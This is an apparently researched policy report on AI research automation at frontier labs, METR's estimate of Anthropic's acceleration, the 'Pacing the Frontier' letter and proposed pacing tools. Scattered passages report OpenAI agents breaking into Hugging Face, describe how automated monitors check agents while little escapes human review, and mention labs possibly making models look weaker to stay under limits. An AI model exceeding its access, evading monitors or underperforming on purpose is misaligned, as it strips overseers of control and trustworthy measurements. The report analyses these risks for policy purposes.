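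METR listed several reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and models may improve faster at these than at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR found the company advancing about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

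The most serious weakness is secrecy. Anthropic could remove anything it wanted from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and its staff disagreed about parts of the data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could use it to withhold the strongest evidence every time.

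McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a company report on the subject within weeks.

METR's result deserves more weight than a company announcement, partly because it surprised METR's own team. Zvi writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. But the investigation covered only one company, and nobody has done the same at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

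### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement takes off only if each round adds at least as much as the one before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a network of causes and effects, and shows that whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by one per cent.

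The product of the elasticities determines whether each round of improvement is smaller or larger than the last. In an invented example with a single loop, AI that is 10% better makes research 5% more productive (an elasticity of 0.5), which makes the next AI 4% better (an elasticity of 0.8). The product is 0.4, so an initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, then 0.64%. The gains shrink towards zero and add up to about 17%. If the product were 1.2, the same 10% would lead to 12%, then 14.4%, and the gains would keep growing.

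In this simplified picture, a loop with a product of 0.5 would fade, but it would still double the total improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that would stop accelerating if the lab stopped adding people and computing power. In September, before METR's report on Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues published a back-of-the-envelope estimate based on existing data. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger. The two teams overlap, since Cunningham works at METR, so their work is not quite independent evidence.

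*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a similar model that also includes time. It uses three quantities. The first is the gain in research productivity that a better AI delivers in practice, which may be smaller than the potential gain because some of it can be lost in testing, training and deployment. The second, called frontier hardness, is how quickly further improvements become harder to achieve as models advance. The third is the delay before a better model makes research more productive. A larger gain speeds up self-improvement and greater hardness slows it, while a longer delay gives people more time between rounds of improvement. A compulsory wait before a new model may do research would lengthen that delay.

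METR looked for signs that progress at Anthropic was getting harder. It found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months, and it saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot tell how close the judgement was.

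In a forecast that Zvi reproduces, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and predicted that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. These forecasts assume that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work already automated, which is the assumption that Amdahl's law gives most reason to doubt. Labs have automated the easier tasks first. Choosing research directions may be much harder to automate, or the next two models may be able to do it. Favaro and Clark lean toward the second view. They argue that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

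People could keep control of a self-sustaining loop if they could still check and stop the systems, but the labs' own figures on this are not reassuring. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them.

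AI systems therefore already do nearly all the checking of AI researchers at Anthropic. This may work well, but the published figures count only what the monitors stopped, not what got past them. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and could not assume that safety work would keep pace. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without such self-improvement, so people can lose control of AI systems, at least briefly, well before the systems can build their successors.

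### What "could be close" can mean

Whether the signers are right depends on what counts as automating AI research. If it means that AI does most of the coding and runs many of the experiments while people choose the direction, two leading labs had probably automated it by the autumn of 2026. A stricter definition would require AI to do the research without people, which no lab has reported for any part of its work that it measured. METR heard at Anthropic that AI mainly assists researchers, although it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

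The signers wrote before Anthropic released its index, OpenAI announced its intern or METR reported its estimate. The public evidence at the time was little more than the essay by Favaro and Clark and a string of benchmark results. Some signers also had unpublished evidence. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the first of the three unreleased models behind METR's estimate in July, the month of the letter. Evidence published since the letter has made the signers' premise more credible, particularly evidence that AI is speeding up progress at one lab.

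The evidence supports "could be close", but not the stronger claim that full automation is close. Nobody knows how hard the remaining work is, and the one published estimate of the loop's strength puts it below the level at which it would sustain itself. METR's figure ranges from 1.3 to three times the old pace. The low end would be an ordinary gain from better tools, while the high end would fit three years of the labs' earlier progress into one. A clearer sign that automation was near would be a growing share of work at AL5 in Anthropic's index, which showed none in August.

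## How companies and commentators received Pacing the Frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within a day of its publication, while Meta and Google did not. In the endorsements, which Zvi reproduces, OpenAI believed that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to help build the tools for doing so with other labs and the open-source community, in work led by the US government. Anthropic wrote that its research, published in June, already pointed to the need for such tools. It told Gold of CNN that the tools should include the ability to slow AI development "so society can prepare".

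Neither company said it was time to slow down, though Anthropic explicitly mentioned slowing down and OpenAI did not use the word. Both also addressed a slightly broader subject than the signers, who had asked for tools to pace "automated AI development". Anthropic wrote about the frontier of AI development in general, and OpenAI wrote about the rate of AI advancement.

On 29 July, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reported. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributes the help to OpenAI researchers, so he may have meant the signers rather than management. Still, the endorsement is poor evidence that staff pressure moved the company, which may have been happy with the wording before anyone signed. Altman wanted the government to hold the tools and make the decisions through a democratic process. He discussed this at the White House, though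 he mainly talked there about the capabilities of Astra, OpenAI's next family of models.

Days earlier, 235 companies had signed a different letter, which defended open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify). Willison notes that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign. A government could protect the release of current open models and still prepare to pace the development of future ones, so OpenAI did not contradict itself by supporting both letters. But the two aims conflict in practice, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

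Meta declined to comment on the July statement, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN. The statement appeared with the signature of Meta's chief scientist, and on the same day Zuckerberg published an op-ed arguing for "individual empowerment" over centralised control (Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He also told the New York Times that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). In August he said the biggest risk of AI was one entity having too much control (Axios' *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

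In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the leading labs to slow down together. Zuckerberg replied that labs should police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel, according to the aggregator site Freedom Bunker. The signers, including some of his own staff, had instead assumed that competition keeps any company from slowing alone.

The nearest thing to a Google position was Hassabis's proposal for a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. Its reviews of new models would be voluntary at first and perhaps binding later. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the statement, listed Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Testing before release would not provide that ability by itself, since a lab could pass every test and keep accelerating.

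### Headlines about a slowdown

CNN and other outlets told readers that lab employees wanted AI development slowed immediately. Notebookcheck's headline was "OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down", although its article began by explaining that they wanted tools to make this possible "if necessary". The AI Daily Brief, a podcast newsletter, used the title *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signers had asked only for tools to make a slowdown possible, and NBC News, according to The Next Web, reported this correctly.

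In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", and demanded that the three companies pause AI development at once. The letter, which Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* prints in full, presents the scientists as supporting this demand, though they had not made it.

Some of the confusion came from people who welcomed the statement, whose remarks readers could easily mistake for what it requested. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, described a thousand employees begging the government to slow things down. Roon, a signer from OpenAI, said that if a magic button could cause a global slowdown, he would press it that day.

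### The argument for preparing early

Zvi supports the request because he thinks a hastily organised slowdown would go badly. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, he opposed forcing labs to slow down, partly because the available tools were poor. He did want labs to move resources into safety work, and any lab that failed safety requirements to stop training frontier models until it could pass. Slowing several companies or countries at once takes diplomacy, technical research and officials who understand the field. If governments begin that work only when the danger is obvious, they will fail to coordinate or use whatever crude methods are available. After the break-in, he considered the preparation more urgent but still did not favour a general pause.

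Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed for much the same reason. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. The AI Daily Brief compared such planning to preparing for a storm that a forecaster considers 50% likely. The comparison is incomplete because a government that has built a means of slowing AI may be more inclined to use it, wisely or not, while preparing for a storm does not make one more likely.

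Ball later wrote that he and most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared AI development to a car travelling at 65 miles per hour. In his analogy, pausing means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until the driver can turn it off. Zvi concludes that many opponents want AI to progress no faster than the signers do, and simply don't expect such a large acceleration.

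Other supporters were more struck by who had signed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to". Wildeford thought the statement seemed almost like "a call for help" from people under competitive pressure to release products faster than they could learn to control them. He also said he didn't think anyone wanted to stop AI now, a claim that is too sweeping given Roon's magic button.

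Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 and has since co-written the forecasts *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, revised his probabilities for five possible futures. Zvi describes him as substantially more hopeful that people will choose wisely. Kokotajlo called the numbers guesses and said they also reflected other evidence from the previous two months, so the revision doesn't measure the letter's effect. Zvi suggests that part of the revision came from learning that so many lab employees were willing to sign, and they would have been willing even if nobody had asked them.

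Two of Zvi's readers disagreed about whether Pacing the Frontier could influence Washington. One argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as the OpenAI staff letter did in 2023, and that the US government was unwilling to cede decisions about a key military technology to international bodies. He compared the signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little political influence despite having built them. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful to officials who know that they don't understand the subject, because a credible public signal makes a wider range of actions easier to justify. This seems plausible for officials who are already inclined to act, but less so for those who are opposed.

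### Too weak, or too vague

Soares went through the statement clause by clause and judged it "decent by the standards of 2024". He approved of the warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, and of the admission that society might need to buy time. He thought most of the rest played down the danger.

He objected to the opening, in which the signers write that a better future "is not guaranteed". By his account, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance of more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would close immediately, and they would look bad if they began a joint statement with the better commutes it might offer. He rejected the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because he thought it assumed that AI was good and needed only a little extra care. He also objected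 to "security measures" and "oversight". He thought neither would restrain machines that had begun to improve themselves in earnest, and that mentioning them made the problem look solvable by ordinary techniques. He took the reference to work "already underway" as a pretence that somebody had the problem under control.

Soares wanted the signers to write that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that with "may", they would not be claiming too much. Zvi also preferred this version but thought that the word "stop" would have put off many signers. He is probably right, because a cautious signer could object to the option itself, even if the wording was tentative. Dawn Song of Meta, for example, signed even though she considered pacing potentially extreme, and she seems unlikely to have endorsed preparations for a halt.

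On the other clauses, Zvi agreed that the opening was too soft but defended security and oversight as necessary, though not sufficient. He read the mention of existing work as a pitch to the White House, which might find it easier to continue a policy than to start one.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed the letter, though his views were more pessimistic than its mild wording suggests. He estimated a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse, and another 30% chance of a future that has some good in it but falls far short of what a wiser civilisation could have achieved. He called these figures very approximate. Like Soares, he disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because he considered avoiding mass death a more pressing reason to act, but he thought the letter was close to the best that so many people could have agreed on.

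Tim Fist, who works on technology policy, was more concerned with what lawmakers could do with the statement. He pointed out that the signers did not say what form an intervention should take or provide evidence of the danger or the speed of progress that would convince a legislator. He suggested starting with the state's ability to monitor AI development, more transparency from the labs, and better enforcement of export controls on chips. He added that any intervention should focus on frontier development and on serious, irreversible harms, and should avoid putting careful labs at a disadvantage.

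Zvi supported these first steps but cautioned that diplomacy also needs an early start. He thought it would have been a serious mistake for the letter to list interventions or give the evidence for them. Each specific measure would have given some potential signers a reason to refuse. But the omission left a difficulty for legislators, who could learn from the letter that more than a thousand experts were worried but not which bill to support.

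Others soon supplied some of the detail missing from the letter. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as moderating when a jurisdiction's developers build AI systems "above a specified capability level", and proposed ways to do it inside the United States. This definition is clearer than anything in the letter, but someone would still have to set the capability level, and Song had already warned against arbitrary thresholds. Thomas wanted to use the extra time for much better methods of understanding what happens inside models, well-funded and experienced outside auditors, more automated research on alignment, and stronger defences against biological attack.

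### "They could just stop"

Many critics asked why people who build AI needed the government's help to build it more slowly. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Samira Khan accused the signers of signalling moral superiority without understanding the problem or taking action. The AI Daily Brief noted that accusations of virtue signalling also came from within the industry, including Google DeepMind.

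Sinofsky's remark is unfair to most of the signers, since an engineer can resign from OpenAI but cannot stop the company. It applies much better to Amodei. The AI Daily Brief complained that co-founders, chief scientists and a chief executive had the standing to propose a date, a first draft of criteria or a coalition, but instead produced a document that "just reads as not serious". The newsletter also expected the public to take "competitive pressure" to mean being unwilling to stop making money while rivals were still making it.

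Vie McCoy of OpenAI answered that this was the first letter of its kind to seem reasonable, because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own. This reasoning again treats the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denied that they were in one. He argued that if a lab's next model might cause a catastrophe, racing ahead while the others slow down is no longer that lab's best outcome. It should stop for its own sake, which would also make it easier for the others to follow. Irving added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. In August Zvi did not think it was dangerous enough yet, but he was much less confident than two weeks earlier.

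A lab can also do a lot without stopping. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote that, as far as he knew, about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on the alignment and control of self-improving systems. OpenAI could raise that number without a treaty or a law. Sinofsky is therefore right about some of what the signers want time for, but not about ways to check that a rival has slowed down too.

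David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised President Trump, made a similar argument in September, though he was responding to Amodei's essay and Altman's support for it, not to the employees' letter. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling the two men to "go ahead". He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a widening lead. He added that they had selfish reasons for caution, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge liability and customers already punished models that behaved unpredictably. He admitted that he could not see what they saw in their labs, and supported their slowing down if it scared them.

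If Sacks was right about the duopoly, outside competition would be a weaker excuse than the labs suggested. But the two companies would still have to trust each other, and an agreement between them might break antitrust law. Sacks dismissed the antitrust worry as a pretext for forming a cartel. Google also did not look like a distant third. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

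Another suspicion is that warnings about AI's dangers serve to advertise its power. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this in May 2025, more than a year before the letter, saying it took legitimate concerns and hyped them beyond any evidence. The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed the letter, responded to the charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said.

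People can sincerely believe something that also suits their employer, so it is more useful to ask whether the claims are true than whether they are sincere. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which supports at least one of them. The advertising theory also fits badly with Sacks's own observation about customers. A business that wants reliable software has little reason to be impressed when its makers warn that they may lose control of it. Investors might react differently, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

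### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can work through costs. Suppose a safety audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a lab that brings in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million. A large company may therefore welcome a rule it finds annoying, because the same rule would ruin a smaller competitor.

The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that America's two leading labs would ask the government to press for limits on the entire sector. Another critic, who posts as Suhail, wanted the government to regulate a lab that releases an unsafe model and leave the rest of the industry alone. That would not address the signers' main worry, since a lab can use a model to build its successor without releasing either. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to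 release.

Critics developed the argument further in the autumn, when Amodei made more specific proposals. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a reply to his September essay, argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits. It says product liability, which grows with what a product does, would cost Anthropic more, and notes that the essay omits it. The article also warns that the experts advising a new regulator would come from nonprofits funded by Anthropic's own investors, naming Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and predicts that METR would do the evaluating. It cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new trunk carriers.

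*Pacing the Frontier* proposed no audits, licences or approval process. Thierer's complaint about the two leading labs is half right, because individual employees signed the letter but both companies endorsed it. Anthropic usually answers charges of regulatory capture by saying that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. Those exemptions protect start-ups, but not a company that has grown just large enough to threaten the leaders and then falls under the rules for the first time.

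Whether pacing would protect the leaders also depends on its design. If regulators capped every lab's capability at a fixed level, the labs behind would catch up while the leaders waited, so a company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to want a cap. If regulators instead made every lab advance at half speed, the order would stay the same and a challenger would need twice as long to close the gap. The signers did not say which design they meant, so critics had reason to worry about the second.

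Sacks has made the capture argument most persistently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called the idea of a standards body, which Hassabis and Amodei both favoured, a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expected models to wait for government tests while China moved ahead.

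Sacks most recently made the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei's legislative proposals of 30 November 2026. These included mandatory safety tests, government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," Sacks wrote, and he accused Amodei's lobbyists of working for something less high-minded than his essays, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports. He was criticizing Amodei's plan for binding rules on every frontier lab, not the July letter, which contained no such rules and had hundreds of signatories from outside Anthropic.

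*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan received little support outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, rejected it as too weak and wanted a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

### The China objection

The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Thierer went further, arguing that a global body would not constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable. Xiaoyin Qu predicted that the next version of Kimi, a leading Chinese model, would not slow down, and proposed giving everyone cheaper AI instead. The timing did not help the signers, who published a day after China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures in a dispute over American sanctions.

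Catalini's question describes a plan the signers did not propose; they asked for an international effort. The AI Daily Brief thought the signers all knew that no pacing scheme could work without China, and that the letter would have been far stronger if they had said so.

O'Callahan, who says he generally despises the Chinese Communist Party, was more hopeful about a deal. He argued that control over AI is as much in China's interest as in America's, so China's public support for AI safety may be sincere. Each side would need to verify what the other was doing, which he expected to be very difficult, but he noted that the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. However, a company could keep publishing ordinary models while its government kept a better one. The day before the letter appeared, Amodei had warned that the truly dangerous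 models might be trained in secret.

*America First*, an essay in the mtslive newsletter, discusses whether the United States could pace AI progress alone. Coordination is necessary only if China could otherwise overtake it, and the essay claims that only one country can produce a frontier model. If so, Americans could use part of their lead to work on safety and still be ahead. Whether this is possible depends on the size of the lead. Axios credited the Chinese model Kimi K3 with frontier-level performance in July, while Amodei wrote in November that American labs were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A six-month lead would allow a short delay, but hardly several years of deliberate pacing.

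Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who favours pacing, would deal with China later. He wants American labs to solve their own coordination problem first, through an industry agreement with narrow antitrust exemptions. That is more practical than waiting for a treaty, but Catalini's opponents would have to start pacing before they could answer his objection.

### The fear of central control

Several critics worried more about who would control a slowdown than about the pace of AI development. Thierer called the prospect of a "global AI gatekeeper" very troubling. The AI Daily Brief was more worried about the US government. It said many AI builders imagined conscientious officials like those in the television series *The West Wing*, when American AI policy actually depended on a handful of advisers and the president's mood on a given day. The newsletter warned that power handed to the government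 does not come back, but conceded that the risk might be worth taking because only a government can organise international coordination.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg offers an alternative, a "balance of power as the foundation of safety", in which widely available AI keeps any one company or state from dominating. Events in July gave this some support, as Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to help fend off OpenAI's agents, according to posts that The AI Daily Brief collected. Spreading access works less well against threats that are easier to carry out than to stop, which may include biological weapons.

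Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised the question again in November in response to Amodei's proposals. He objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, had given a partial answer at the time. He wanted decisions about pace to be made democratically, which he thought was impossible unless the public first learned more about how labs train their models and use them internally. Transparency would help voters judge regulators as well as labs, but it would not give them a way to take the kill switch away from officials.

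Hammond thought the critics were comparing a regulated future with an alternative that was not available. He wrote that a lab that fully automated its research could make several months' worth of progress every day, and that no American law expressly forbade it to let the process run indefinitely. This could lead to a runaway concentration of power in whoever owned the fastest system, or in the system itself. He argued that people who care about liberty should therefore want an agreed way to add delays. He compared this to the bargain described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people submit to a common authority so that they can stop killing one another.

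The reply is persuasive if progress becomes that fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was about twice the earlier pace, far slower than a new generation every day. At twice the earlier pace, critics can reasonably say that courts, customers and ordinary regulators still have time to react, and that a new authority over the whole frontier is the greater danger.

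## Tools for pacing AI development, and how they would work

How much power pacing would give governments depends on the tools used, which *Pacing the Frontier* did not name. Researchers had already designed some, and in November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed more. The proposals differ mainly in what they measure: computing power, how well a model predicts text, how old a model is, or how dangerous testers find it.

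### A game with two companies

Putting numbers on the prisoner's dilemma shows how much checking a slowdown would need. In this invented example, companies A and B each choose to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each gain one point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. OpenAI has written something like this into its own rules. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

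Now suppose an inspector catches a racing company with probability *p*, and the company then loses *k*. Racing against a rival that slows down is worth 4 − *pk* on average, so the company gains nothing by racing as long as *pk* is at least 1. The chance of detection must be at least 50% if the penalty is 2, but only 25% if the penalty is 4. Roughly speaking, technical tools raise *p* and governance tools raise *k*.

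The size of the prize also matters. If racing alone were worth 10, perhaps because the winner would be first to automate its research, *pk* would have to reach 7. A penalty of 2 would then deter nobody, even if the inspector caught every violation.

The game leaves out a good deal. Real labs deal with each other repeatedly, so a lab that cheats may lose its rivals' cooperation later, which makes a slowdown easier to maintain. There are also more than two labs, and they are in rival countries. Inspectors sometimes accuse labs that have complied, and they may catch a cheating lab too late if a few months of racing are enough to win. The payoffs leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to the companies and everyone else.

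In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue for taking "low-regret" steps now, meaning steps that do little harm if the risks prove overblown. Research on detection fits that description better than penalties do.

### Counting chips and operations

The most detailed plan for checking computing power comes from people who want to halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty, drafted at MIRI, that would limit how many arithmetic operations may go into training a model. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and would be monitored. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24. That ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January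 2025, took about four times as many. Governments that wanted to pace AI instead of halting it could presumably use the same system with a higher ceiling, and raise it over time.

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies make them, so inspectors may be able to track them. Intelligence and police agencies would first look for existing chips, using supply records, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers, and would also track new chips as factories produced them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors with physical access to these facilities would check whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one. The United States and China would lead the governing council, and each could also check on the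 other independently. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and, if those failed, other action to disrupt their work.

The main weakness is that better algorithms need fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes about 1,300 today. They would therefore also restrict some research, and check on it through interviews and whistleblower programmes. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But ideas are much harder to find than data centres, and somebody would have to decide which ideas to forbid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce such a ban, leaves open which ideas it should cover.

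A limit on training also misses much of what worried the signers in July, because a lab that sets thousands of AI agents to work on research is running a model rather than training one. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do a substantial part of AI development, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. They wanted the halt to come before that point. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, so there was probably not much time left to halt before then.

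Another approach is to regulate what models can do, regardless of what went into them. Inspectors would need to confirm that test results are genuine, because a lab could otherwise submit the scores of a weaker model than the one it was using. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines this task and two others, finding computers and checking that they are not being used for a large training run.

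### A ceiling on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting the result of training instead of the computing power that goes into it. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends measuring this result by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

To measure perplexity, a lab runs a model on text it was not trained on and records the probability *q* the model gave to each correct next token. The average of −ln *q* is the log-perplexity, and a lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

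OpenAI's scores, which it measures on its own internal code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics after it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

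The score has an advantage over counting chips because it improves both when a lab buys more computers and when people or AI systems find a better pretraining algorithm. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus gave much the same reason for preferring perplexity to computing power alone as a basis for pacing, in a comment that Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A ceiling can also take effect before anyone has discovered a danger. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, an older scheme, would have developers pause after a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, which protects people only from dangers that somebody has thought to test for.

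Perplexity's main weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without improving its perplexity score. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

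Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between labs because labs divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An outside tester could test every lab's models on the same secret text, but a lab close to the limit would have a reason to make its model look worse than it was. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. That matters less for setting safety limits, since an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

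Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Reuters, as relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), reported that he also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. In the game's terms, he has suggested a way to define racing but has not yet supplied *p* or *k*.

### Limits on capability relative to people

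Altman and Brockman built on Pachocki's idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second proposal is more radical because it would restrain even a perfectly aligned AI system. They argue that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, however good its intentions.

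They would measure capability using perplexity and other evaluations, and they think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so they would need another scale to say how far a model's abilities exceeded a person's.

The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as human capabilities grew. If human capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, each better model would help justify the next. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

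Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role. It also cites criticism that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Until those questions are answered, the labs would have only a promise to each other, and each could gain by breaking it.

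### Antitrust law as an obstacle

AI companies may violate US antitrust law just by promising each other to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to reduce their industry's output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exceptions, such as one for cooperative research, only partly protect companies.

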